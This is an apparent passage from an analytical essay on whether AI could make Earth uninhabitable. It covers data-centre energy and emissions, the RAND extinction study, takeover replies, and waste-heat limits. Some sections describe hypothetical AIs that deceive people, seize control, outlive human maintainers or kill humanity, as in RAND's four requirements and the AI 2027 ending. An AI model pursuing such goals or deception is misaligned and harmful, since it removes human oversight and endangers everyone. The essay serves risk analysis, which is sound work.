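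But shared damage weakens this objection. A company can serve its shareholders faithfully and still pollute, because they receive all of the profit and suffer only a small part of the harm. Similarly, even if every AI did exactly what its owners wanted, the AIs together could still ruin the air and water for everyone. Companies already do this without AI. Critch and Russell point to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very difficult to shut down or even regulate.

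A reviewer who greatly admired Critch's post was unconvinced that the most efficient companies would always win. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against automation. Both would slow the process and perhaps give governments time to act. Another reviewer thought that most of the danger comes from AIs with their own goals, and that the post distracts from them.

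The story is weakest at its end, where farmland, water and oxygen disappear in a single sentence with no quantities. Companies could take farmland by building on it. They would compete with people for fresh water, but since they use it themselves, they would also have a reason to produce more. Using up oxygen, which makes up a fifth of the air, would take far more industry than covering fields.

### People who can no longer pay

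Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover. About 60% of US economic output now goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, so companies have good reason to supply what people want. The researchers argue that if AI did the work, most people would lose their wages and companies would have much less reason to serve them. AIs might then outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until even necessities such as food became unaffordable. Markets might also stop maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive.

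People would then starve on a planet that could still feed them. This would be more like a famine in which there is food but the poor can't buy it, so Earth would not be uninhabitable in the strict sense. Such a famine would take much less industry than heating the whole planet, so it could come much earlier. Environmental ruin could also follow, since people without money or political influence would struggle to make anyone protect the air and soil. Kulveit and colleagues note that even the worst regimes of the past relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. An automated economy would not rely on people, so failing to meet their needs would not make it collapse.

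*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while mines and power stations still needed human workers, those workers would keep some bargaining power.

### How fast it would happen

Landry estimates that selection among machine parts would destroy the world's ecosystems in less than 500 years. Ellen argues that it would happen this quickly because the machines would start with software and factories that people had already built, copy code almost instantly, and replace hardware in days or months, whereas humans take decades to raise a new generation. These are good reasons to expect machines to evolve faster than animals, but they don't show how long the destruction would take. One commenter suspected that the proof, if there was one, relied on infinite time. The post's author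 denied this but offered no calculation.

Critch takes no position on how fast his story would unfold. By the second year of his fastest version, companies that consist entirely of software are building factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more per day until its resources run out. If each covered one hectare and none shut down, a single factory would become 13 billion in 13 days, enough to cover most of Earth's land. Real factories would run short of materials and power long before that, so this calculation does not predict actual growth. People would have only months to notice the damage and respond in Critch's fastest version, whereas they might have generations on Landry's estimate.

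## The view that AI's environmental damage has already begun

The data centres that run today's AI together already use as much electricity as a large country, whereas the machine economies that Critch, Landry and Ellen describe do not exist yet. Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026) work with UNU-INWEH, the United Nations University's institute for water and the environment. In *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, they argue that AI depends on power stations, cooling systems and mines, and that the places that host these suffer the environmental damage while people elsewhere enjoy the benefits.

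Most people who make this case do not expect Earth to become uninhabitable. In UNRIC's *UN Scientists*, a summary from the UN's information service, Kaveh Madani, the institute's director, says the report is not a case against AI. To conclude that present harms could lead to the end of humanity, one must also argue that many moderate harms could add up.

### Electricity and emissions

Most estimates start from data collected by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA puts data centres' electricity use in 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, a trillion watts for one hour), up 17% from the year before and about 1.5% of the world's electricity. Much of that electricity runs email, streaming and banking. In Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), Hannah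 Ritchie uses IEA data to attribute 155 TWh to AI-focused centres, about a third of the total and 0.1 to 0.2% of all the energy people use. The split is rough because many centres do both kinds of work. VU Amsterdam's *AI's hidden carbon and water footprint* (2025) puts AI's share of data centres' electricity in 2024 at only 15 to 20%.

The total is uncertain too. Ritchie compares the IEA's figure with an estimate from the Energy Institute and S&P Global of 788 TWh, including cryptocurrency mining. Subtracting the 150 to 200 TWh that mining probably uses leaves around 600 TWh. UNU-INWEH estimates 448 TWh, so the true number could be a quarter higher than the IEA's or a little lower.

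The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of the world's electricity, with AI-focused centres using three times as much as in 2025. This projection is fairly firm because companies are already building many of the centres, and shortages of turbines, transformers and memory chips make much faster growth unlikely. For 2035, the IEA's 2025 base case was about 1,200 TWh, and PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030* reports a high case of around 4.4% of world electricity. Nobody can be confident about the 2030s, because the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year while people keep moving to heavier tasks. Ritchie gives about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical chatbot query and 50 for a request to an AI agent that reasons through several steps.

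Coal and gas supply nearly 60% of data centres' power, according to Climate Interactive's *Data centers and artificial intelligence in En-ROADS*, a guide to a climate simulator. Demand from data centres in northern Virginia has also led utilities to put off closing coal plants, according to eWeek's *AI Surge in 2025 Generated As Much CO2 As NYC*. Some developers, tired of waiting for grid connections, plan to burn gas on site. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides, counts 47 gigawatts (GW, billions of watts) of such projects in the United States, though the IEA expects only 15 to 27 GW worldwide by 2030. Burning these fuels also releases fine particles and nitrogen oxides, which cause lung disease and early deaths. On-site plants could bring that pollution close to cities, since 19 of the 21 large AI centres under construction in the United States are within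 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people.

The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates that generating electricity for data centres releases about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.5% of the 35 billion tonnes from all fuel burning. WABE's *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers* reports UNU-INWEH's figure of 189 million tonnes for 2025. For AI alone, Alex de Vries-Gao's *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (2025) estimates 33 to 80 million tonnes, a wide range because technology companies do not publish the data needed to narrow it.

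The projections differ more. UNU-INWEH expects 399 million tonnes in 2030, while the IEA expects about 350 million in 2035, when data centres will be using more electricity. The difference seems to arise because UNU-INWEH's figures imply 0.42 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in both 2025 and 2030, as if grids would get no cleaner, whereas the IEA assumes they will. An IEA article in the Italian magazine RiEnergia gives a figure of 500 million tonnes in 2035 if AI is adopted rapidly. Even if coal generated all 950 TWh of data-centre electricity in 2030, at roughly 1 kg per kilowatt-hour, the total would stay below a billion tonnes.

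These figures leave out some sources of emissions. e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels* notes that the IEA does not count emissions from making chips or from the steel and cement in the buildings. Chip plants also release small amounts of fluorinated gases, which warm the planet far more per tonne than carbon dioxide. *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion* (Kolasi and Damiani, 2026) attributes 1.2% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions to AI, more than five times what others report. This estimate is self-published, but it is useful as an upper figure.

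### Water, mining and waste

Water estimates vary even more than those for electricity, mainly because researchers count different things. *Code, carbon, kilowatts*, a study by the insurer Allianz, says data centres consumed 814 billion litres in 2025 and could need 1.3 to 1.8 trillion by 2030. De Vries-Gao's range for AI alone in 2025 is 313 to 765 billion litres. If AI uses about a third of data centres' power, only the bottom of his range fits Allianz's total.

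Sustainability Online's *Data centres' water footprint could match needs of 1.3 billion people* reports a much larger figure from UNU-INWEH, 9.3 trillion litres a year by 2030, which it compares with the household needs of 1.3 billion people in sub-Saharan Africa. This is the water footprint of generating the data centres' electricity and excludes the water that cools the servers. The comparison is less dramatic than it sounds, because it allows each person only about 20 litres a day. Shared among everyone on Earth, the total is about 3 litres per person per day.

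World totals are a poor guide to how a new data centre affects a dry district. A large data centre can use as much water as a town of 10,000 to 50,000 people, and Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes protests over water in Johor, a Malaysian state with many data centres. Aczel and colleagues stress that low-carbon electricity can still need a lot of water or land, so switching to cleaner power would not always help.

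The damage from mining and waste is harder to measure. Climate Interactive cites a UN estimate that making a 2 kg computer takes about 800 kg of raw materials, many of them from destructive mines. Servers wear out or become obsolete quickly, and they often contain lead, mercury and cadmium, which can poison people and soil if the servers aren't disposed of properly. Envirotec's *UN report warns AI boom could intensify pressure on water* (2026) lists mining and electronic waste among the burdens that the UNU-INWEH report describes, but Aczel and colleagues calculated footprints only for carbon, water and land. The harm is real and mostly local, but without a reliable estimate of how much mining and waste AI causes, we can't say how fast it is growing.

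### How moderate harms might add up

Many researchers treat harms like these as separate from human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, told CNN in 2023 that his fears differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, whose concerns he did not consider "existentially serious". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) thinks this division is a mistake.

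She contrasts two ways that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the "decisive" version, a superintelligence causes it abruptly. In the "accumulative" version, many smaller disruptions interact over years and weaken the systems that societies need to recover from shocks. Eventually, a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a large total.

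Her example is set in 2040. Fabricated content has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. People cannot organise a response because they no longer trust any source of information, and regional conflicts become larger wars.

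Kasirzadeh lists AI's energy use among its social risks, but the environment plays no part in this collapse. It could easily be added, since a blackout would kill more people during a severe heatwave than in mild weather, and a country short of water would have less to spare for its neighbours. Kemp's scenario of warming, war and smallpox has much the same structure. But neither collapse would make Earth uninhabitable, even if it killed everyone.

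She considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads fast, but the world economy recovered from it, and her argument depends on a collapse from which there is no recovery. She also considers the objection that nobody could predict the effects of so many interacting causes. She replies that the world really is that complicated and that regulators should watch for signs of growing fragility. This is sensible advice, but she doesn't say how to set the critical thresholds, so we cannot tell whether society is close to one. The physical side of the argument is easier to check because tonnes of carbon dioxide can be added together, unlike lost trust and lost jobs.

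### Emissions that AI might prevent

AI might also reduce total emissions. The IEA estimates that wide use of existing AI applications, without any new discoveries, could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, four times what it expects data centres to emit that year. Software can find methane leaks in satellite images so that gas companies repair them sooner. It can also save about 10% of the energy used in some buildings by adjusting their heating and cooling, and 5 to 10% in vehicles through better routes and driving.

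That figure is for what could happen, though, and the IEA says there is "currently no momentum" to ensure it. Energy companies told the agency that a lack of digital skills was their biggest obstacle, and only 2% of the money raised by energy start-ups has gone to those focused on AI, according to the RiEnergia article. Changes in behaviour may also cancel out some savings, for example if people switch from trains and buses to self-driving cars. Climate Interactive expects AI to increase emissions at first and its benefits to outweigh this later. But it warns that fossil fuel producers, which it calls the biggest users of AI, may use it to find more oil and gas.

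Economic growth from AI could matter as much as data centre emissions or the savings AI makes possible. The IEA calculates that an economy made more productive by AI would use 1 to 4% more energy in 2035 than it otherwise would. With today's mix of fuels, 4% more energy would add about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, enough to cancel the entire saving. Data centres are already producing emissions, while the savings depend on choices that most companies have not yet made, so it is safer to count the emissions in full and treat the savings as only a possibility.

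### The warming this would cause

The servers' own heat barely warms the planet. Using 485 TWh in a year releases heat at an average rate of 55 GW, or 0.0001 W/m² when spread over Earth's surface. That is about one four-hundredth of the heat from all human energy use, and it warms the planet by about 0.0001 K, even with climate feedbacks. Climate Interactive's baseline projection for 2100 is nearly 6,500 TWh, which would add roughly 0.001 K.

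Carbon dioxide from data centres' power supply matters more than the heat from their servers because its warming effect builds up. The heat soon escapes to space, whereas much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. The IPCC's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide causes about 0.45 K of warming. At that rate, a year of data-centre emissions adds about as much warming as the servers' heat does, but the next year's emissions add the same amount again.

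Climate Interactive projects that data-centre emissions will rise slowly to 1.25 billion tonnes a year by 2100. The table uses that final rate for a whole century, which is a deliberate overestimate of the projected total. The rate is also about twice Kolasi and Damiani's estimate for today.

| Source of emissions | Billion tonnes of CO₂ a year | Warming from one year | Warming from a century at this rate |
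|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres in 2025 | 0.19 | 0.00009 K | 0.009 K |
| Data centres, high projection | 1.25 | 0.0006 K | 0.06 K |
| All fuel burning in 2024 | 35 | 0.016 K | 1.6 K |

The IPCC's figure is uncertain by about 40% in either direction, so emissions in the high projection might cause 0.08 K of warming instead of 0.06 K. If AI-driven growth also added 1.4 billion tonnes of emissions a year throughout the century, and AI prevented no emissions, the two together would cause about 0.12 K.

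A tenth of a degree is a real contribution to climate change. Heatwaves already kill people, and governments trying to limit warming would have to make equal cuts elsewhere. But on the rough estimate given earlier, the last outdoor refuge would probably disappear only after 15 to 30 K of warming. Even the lower figure is more than 100 times the warming that a century of these emissions would cause.

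## The view that it would take intent, and how it differs from misuse

Emissions on today's scale fall far short of making Earth uninhabitable, and Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon think no one could make it so without trying to. They give their reasons in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), a report from RAND, an American research organisation.

### The RAND study

Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They reasoned that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for an AI to kill them all with any tool it might have. They then tried to prove themselves wrong by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change to kill everyone, not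 just cause civilisation to collapse. They didn't consider whether an AI would want to kill people, only whether it could succeed if it tried.

They found no plausible way for an AI to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the 12,000 or so warheads that nine countries hold, some people would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the smoke dimming the Sun. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's usable farmland. *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, adds that RAND thinks AI could not cause a nuclear launch "at present" because of strict safeguards, but that this could change if governments gave AI a part in launch decisions.

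The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, a disease would have to kill all but about one person in 1.7 million. The team thought several pathogens together might come close, but some communities would shut themselves off, and the AI would have to reach them in another way. In the article, Vermeer calls this a plausible extinction threat. In the report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team is more cautious and says it could neither establish that extinction was likely nor rule it out.

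Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI could not cause extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change, because people would move to places that were still habitable, as far as the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the plastic people make in a year, would leave no place on Earth where humans could survive. If that figure is right, the gases would make Earth uninhabitable in the strict sense.

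The RAND team called only this one of the three scenarios "a true extinction threat", and accepted that it might disprove their hypothesis. Isolation can protect a community from disease, and distance can protect it from bombs, but everyone shares the same atmosphere. The team could not see how much an AI would contribute to such a scheme.

They also concluded that an AI would need all four of these things to wipe out humanity:

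- the goal of causing human extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or missile launchers;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not notice what it is doing;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Vermeer thinks someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He does not call the idea of extinction absurd, but because people care about AI's benefits, he opposes halting its development to prevent something so uncertain.

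### Whether it could happen by accident

Vermeer writes that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. The report's reason for the gases is that anyone making them on that scale would have to hide it from observers, which takes intent. This reasoning works for a secret plan, since long-lived gases spread through the whole atmosphere and air samples taken almost anywhere would show them building up.

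The argument works less well for damage that people can see and choose to put up with. A few hundred megatonnes is only about 1% of the carbon dioxide that fuel burning releases every year. Nobody hides those emissions, and hardly anyone wants the warming they cause, but they continue because people want the energy. A government that saw a dangerous gas building up could ban it much more easily than fossil fuels, so RAND is probably right that a lethal release of such gases would not happen unintentionally while governments were still in charge. But RAND studied three weapons, not industrial growth, so its "not by accident" conclusion is very little evidence about waste heat or lost farmland in an economy that keeps expanding for other reasons.

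An outcome can also be foreseen without being intended. A shipping company may know that its ships will hit some whales and send them out anyway, without wanting to kill any. Sable, the fictional AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, overheats Earth in this way. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies risks by features such as intent and competence, says that a single AI could cause a catastrophe without intending to, but only if it is competent enough to carry out plans that end in one.

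A machine economy that ruined Earth as a side effect would therefore need only some of the things on RAND's list. It would have to control physical systems on a much larger scale than a chemical plant, and run without people. Any goal that required ever more industry could replace the goal of extinction. The machine economy would need to deceive people only if they objected, and in Critch's story of the production web, people welcome the companies for years because goods are cheap.

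Another version of the view that intent is necessary puts all the responsibility on people. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), an opinion column, argues that everything an AI does comes down to human activity, and that RAND's three scenarios "all require human action". People are responsible for what they build and leave unattended, but they can be responsible for a disaster that none of them intended, as they are for climate change. The column also omits RAND's condition that an AI would have to manage without people to succeed.

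That condition is a serious obstacle. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into steps, includes one speaker's argument that AI will become powerful long before it can survive without human infrastructure, so a collapse of civilisation would end the AI but leave some people alive. This is a good argument against extinction by any AI that still depends on people. That dependence also limits side effects, because a machine economy that needed human workers would stop when they died. Its waste heat would soon stop too, but any long-lived gases it had released would keep warming the planet.

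Another speaker in the same collection says a system that destroys its surroundings also destroys itself, so it cannot spread worldwide. That would be true of machines that failed in the same conditions as people, but not of machines that tolerated more heat or needed no crops.

### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity's survival, replied to RAND a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, objecting that RAND had asked how an AI could kill everyone outright, which conquerors rarely do. In 1940, German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, then surrendered. That is about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. The Observatory thinks an AI could take control by killing a similarly small share of people, perhaps with the help of propaganda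 or people hired with stolen money. After that, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

The point about time is strong. RAND expects survivors mainly because an AI would have to find every isolated community while the power stations and data centres it ran on were failing. An AI that already had secure control and its own power supply could take decades to find them. The number of people who would survive one attack is therefore a poor guide to how many would survive a hundred years under such an AI.

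But the Observatory assumes the hardest step, taking control. The bombers struck Rotterdam four days into an invasion that the Dutch army was already losing, so Germany needed more than a bombing that killed 1,150 people to gain control. An AI would need something equivalent to the invading army, so it would have to meet RAND's requirements for physical power and independence from human maintainers. German rule in the Netherlands also ended after five years, because other countries were still fighting. For the Observatory's argument to work, an AI would have to take control of the whole world and keep it.

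The Observatory also complains that RAND gives no reason why a superintelligence would stick to three methods that humans thought of. This is fair, because our failure to describe a method doesn't show that none exists. But nobody can test a claim about an unspecified method, and one reader of the post asked for a concrete example. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, similarly objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Vermeer has more recently described predictions of extinction as "prophecies" that rest on untestable assumptions.

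The Observatory writes that an AI in control could cause extinction "if desired", so it too mainly addresses an AI that wants people dead. Its argument matters more for side effects than it seems to recognise. RAND relies on people noticing a dangerous build-up and stopping it. If people had lost control, they could notice the build-up but be unable to stop it, and an industry growing for reasons unrelated to harming people would have enough time to ruin the planet.

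### Side effects, misuse and deliberate killing

Most public warnings about AI and extinction are about weapons. Axios reports that experts worry people will weaponise very powerful AI or lose control of it. In October 2026, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* published a list of 17 major threats to human health over the next 75 years. UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity* reports that the commission named malicious use of AI, especially to create biological weapons, and nuclear war as possible causes of extinction, though it thought both unlikely. The commission listed the climate crisis as a cause of enormous harm, but not of extinction.

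The commission's 17 threats include neither loss of control over AI nor runaway machine industry. It chose threats for which it could model the loss of healthy years of life and saw realistic ways to intervene. Either would be hard to do for an economy that does not exist, so the omission doesn't mean the commission judged these threats impossible.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, include the case that the commission leaves out. They sort stories of AI killing all or nearly all humans by who means to kill: states, institutions such as companies, individuals, AI systems, or nobody. In the story where nobody means to kill, robots gain legal rights, do almost all paid work by the early 2030s, and become the main customers for what the economy produces. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels and other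 equipment for machines pays better than growing food. Pollution that is harmless to machines also gets worse. People protest, but they have little money and few votes, and most of those who remain die of hunger or other effects of the machine economy within a few years of the world giving up agriculture.

Even in this story, the machines deliberately kill some people, getting rid of violent protesters "as pests". Critch and Tsimerman still call it unintentional because nobody sets out to kill humanity, and most people die of hunger rather than in the fighting. But killing the protesters helps keep the fields covered, so intent plays a larger part than the word "unintentional" suggests.

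The table compares side effects with misuse and with deliberate killing by an AI. The lengths of time are rough guesses, since none of these has ever happened.

| | Misuse by people | Deliberate killing by an AI | Side effect of industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who intends the deaths | A person, group or state | The AI | Nobody, though someone may foresee them |
| Industry needed | A laboratory or an existing arsenal | Enough for the AI to outlast people | Hundreds of times today's energy use for lethal heat, less for loss of farmland |
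| Time taken | Weeks to years | Days to decades | Years to centuries |
| Visible in advance | Hardly, if the plotters are careful | Hardly, if the AI hides its plans | Yes, for most of that time |
| Who might survive | Isolated communities | Anyone the AI can't find | People in the last cool or fertile places |
| Main safeguards | Refusing dangerous requests, screening users, deterrence | Tests for hidden goals, limits on access, shutdown | Enforced limits on energy, land use and pollution |

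Misuse and industrial growth call for different safeguards because their warning signs differ. In September 2026, according to the Associated Press article, Anthropic said that its systems had blocked a request for help with research that could have made a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. An AI company can block such a request because it looks dangerous on its own. The requests behind industrial growth are ordinary, such as finding copper, designing a cheaper reactor or keeping a factory running overnight. Each is legal and useful, and the damage comes only from their combined effect. An AI that reliably refused to help with weapons would still help with all of these, and screening users would not prevent the damage, since the users would be power companies and manufacturers.

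Deterrence has a similar limit. Broad and Metz point out in *AI could possibly end humanity* that deterrence can work against intentional threats. A state that could make a biological weapon may hold back for fear of retaliation, but a growing economy has no attacker to threaten. Fines and taxes could influence the factories' owners, but only if those owners were still people and courts could still collect the money.

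Limits on energy use would also fail to stop a small group with a pathogen, since such an attack needs hardly any energy. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue more generally in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that misalignment, misuse and competition between companies need not have the same causes or safeguards. Vermeer recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, watching for pandemics, restricting gases that heat the planet and investing in AI safety research. Of these measures, only the restrictions on gases act directly on the climate, and they would not reduce waste heat.

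Sienicki and Sienicki also insist that extinction needs a separate argument from a terrible disaster, because people live in so many places and conditions. Anyone arguing that misuse could cause extinction has to explain how an attack would reach the communities that isolate themselves. Anyone arguing that side effects could cause it has to show that the last refuge would disappear before the machine economy stopped growing. If that economy levelled off at 12 K of warming, it could kill billions of people and still leave some places habitable.

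Side effects would at least give people more warning. Nobody could hide the factories or the rising temperatures, and people would have years to respond unless growth was extraordinarily fast. But the warning would help only if people could still act on it, and in Critch's production web scenario they understand the danger too late.

### Mixed cases

RAND's gas scenario does not fit neatly into the table because an AI or a group of people would deliberately damage the climate in order to kill people. Controls on chemical plants would help whatever the motive, but having AI systems refuse dangerous requests would help only if the plotters needed an AI's help.

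Failed climate engineering would be the opposite, a large environmental change made with good intentions. Suppose governments used AI to run a scheme that reflected some sunlight back into space. Blocking 1% of sunlight would reduce the heat Earth absorbs by about 2.4 W/m² and cool the planet by nearly 2 K. If the scheme broke down, the warming it had been offsetting would return, probably within a few decades, leaving crops and wildlife little time to adjust. But the planet would end up only about as warm as it would have been without the scheme, so if ordinary emissions had caused the warming, the failure alone would be very unlikely to make Earth uninhabitable. Kemp's scenario also requires a nuclear war and an engineered disease.

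The danger would be much greater if a machine economy blocked some sunlight to offset its own waste heat. The hidden warming would then grow with the industry, and could become many times larger than any warming that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels is likely to cause. If the sunshade failed while the factories kept running, people would be exposed to all of that warming. If the factories stopped while the sunshade stayed in place, Earth would become too cold. Refusing malicious requests would not prevent either failure, because neither would result from such a request. Backup systems and a way to wind down the scheme slowly would be more useful.

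An AI might also change the air to benefit its machines, for example by removing the oxygen and moisture that corrode metal, knowing that people could not live in the new air. One test of intent is whether the plan would have failed if everyone had somehow survived. A plan to prevent rust would still have succeeded, so the deaths would be a side effect. The difference might hardly matter in practice, because people would fight to keep the air breathable. The AI would have to deceive or overpower them, and the safeguards against it would be the same as those against an AI that killed deliberately.

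Critch and Tsimerman's story about an AI that does intend to kill also ends with the loss of the biosphere. After a world war that kills a large share of humanity, the AI systems on the winning side build an economy that doesn't need people. They then harvest living things, including the remaining humans, for fuel and building material.

People could also start runaway growth on purpose. Critch and Tsimerman list several reasons why someone might want humanity to die out, including the hope that AI would make a fresh start without human faults. Someone with that hope could try to release machines that build more machines, and leave them to expand. This would be misuse, but the deaths would come from the same processes as in an unintended disaster. Refusals and user screening might prevent the release, because the person would need help at the start. Once the machines could mine, build and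 repair for themselves, it would make no difference who had released them or why.

### Whether an AI would kill people sooner by other means

An AI with enough industry to overheat Earth would have many faster ways to kill everyone. If it used one of them, the planet might still become uninhabitable, but everyone would already be dead.

The best-known story of this kind is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in 2025. It splits into two endings in late 2027, and humanity dies out in only one of them. In that ending, the AI first builds a robot economy and spreads factories and solar panels around where people live. In 2030, when people have become too much of an obstacle, it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. The AI takes the land for industry, much as in the stories of side effects, but it kills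 people to clear the land rather than waiting for them to starve or overheat.

A hostile and capable AI would probably kill people by other means before its waste heat became lethal. It could probably manage without people on no more power than today's economy uses, while lethal heat would take hundreds of times as much. A 256-fold increase is eight doublings, and an AI that saw people as a threat could attack at any point during them. It would have good reason to attack early, since people might sabotage its power plants.

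Killing everyone quickly may be hard, however. Thomas Larsen, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, told Scripps News that he could easily imagine a much smarter AI tricking someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, told the same outlet that such a design would probably fail because so many steps have to go right in the right order. An AI could not rehearse an attack on the whole world, and a failed attempt would alert the survivors. As long as people could still fight back, an AI might find it safer to trade with them.

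An AI would also have less reason to attack people as the machine economy grew. Once people could no longer threaten it, killing them would not be worth the trouble, but the AI would not slow its factories to keep them alive either. Training might have a similar effect. Developers already teach systems to refuse direct help with weapons, and a future AI might learn never to attack anyone but not learn to avoid harm that builds up from ordinary work. This is speculative, but such an AI would be more likely to cause human extinction through side effects than through deliberate killing.

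The objection is weakest against stories in which no single AI is in charge. Competing companies could get rid of people without ever making a joint plan to do so. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of the robot economy, people are a minority of voters by the time the farms disappear, and most of them starve although nobody planned to wipe them out.

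## How much waste heat would be lethal

Waste heat from industry would become lethal at somewhere between a few hundred and a few thousand times humanity's present energy use of about 20 TW. This estimate combines the limits of human survival with equations that physicists worked out long before anyone connected the problem with AI. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate would amplify the heating, and because "lethal" can mean anything from making some regions dangerous to leaving nowhere on Earth where people could survive.

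### A limit older than AI

When the world had about 3 billion people, Time magazine reported that the British physicist John Fremlin trusted human ingenuity to keep producing enough food, but thought people's body heat would eventually stop the population from growing. At 100 W each, 100 trillion people would give off 10,000 TW, or 500 times present energy use.

Machines can release far more heat than bodies. Balbi and Lingam quote a warning from the Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko's *Effect of Solar Radiation Variations* (1969) that, if energy use kept growing at the same rate, heat from human activity would be comparable with the heat Earth receives from the Sun in less than 200 years. The paper also contains an early estimate of climate sensitivity. Budyko compared periods in which dust dimmed sunlight by different amounts and found that a 1% change in sunlight went with a temperature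 change of 1.1 °C.

Nuclear fusion made the question more pressing because its fuel would be almost unlimited. According to *Global Warming by Anthropogenic Heat, a Main Problem of Fusion Techniques* (Arnold, 2016), the German nuclear physicist Robert Döpel calculated in 1973 how growing energy production would affect the climate. The radio astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner argued in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (1975) that settling other worlds could not solve the crisis of population growth. He thought waste heat should warm Earth by no more than 1 K, which by his figures allowed 2,100 TW. He did not mention greenhouse gases.

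*Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018) updated von Hoerner's work. It calculated that 22,000 TW of waste heat would warm Earth by 12 °C, enough to make large regions lethal outdoors, and that 12,000 TW would warm it by 7 °C. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson had revived the subject in 2008, and he restated his result in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014). If machines added 4% to the heat that Earth absorbs from the Sun, or about 4,800 TW, the surface would warm by 3 °C. Adding 14% would warm it by 10 °C.

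These results agree closely because they all come from nearly the same one-line equation, so their agreement helps confirm the arithmetic but is little evidence about the climate. Flanner, Lawrence and colleagues used a full climate model instead in *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models* (2009). They divided each country's energy use according to where its people live and released the heat into the lowest layer of the model's air. In their scenario for 2100, waste heat averaged 0.19 W/m² worldwide and warmed the surface by 0.4 to 0.9 °C at continental scales. Their scenarios for 2005 and 2040 produced no clear warming at those scales.

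Waste heat is already noticeable where people use a lot of energy. *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, a page about Flanner's data by the American atmospheric research organisation UCAR, gives the 2005 average as 0.028 W/m² worldwide but 0.68 W/m² in western Europe.

### Balbi and Lingam's model

Balbi and Lingam begin with a slightly longer version of the heat balance introduced earlier:

S(1 − A)/4 + ½εσT⁴ + Q = σT⁴

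The left-hand side is the average heat that each square metre of the surface receives from sunlight, the atmosphere and machines. The right-hand side is the heat that the surface radiates. The only new symbol is ε, the share of the surface's infrared that the atmosphere absorbs. As before, S is the sunlight arriving above the atmosphere, A the albedo, Q the waste heat, T the surface temperature and σ the physical constant that relates temperature to radiated heat.

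The ½ appears because the atmosphere sends half of the infrared it absorbs back down and the other half out to space. Moving the term with the ½ to the right side gives the shorter equation, S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴, where τ = 1 − ε/2. A τ of about 0.6 means the atmosphere absorbs nearly 80% of the surface's infrared.

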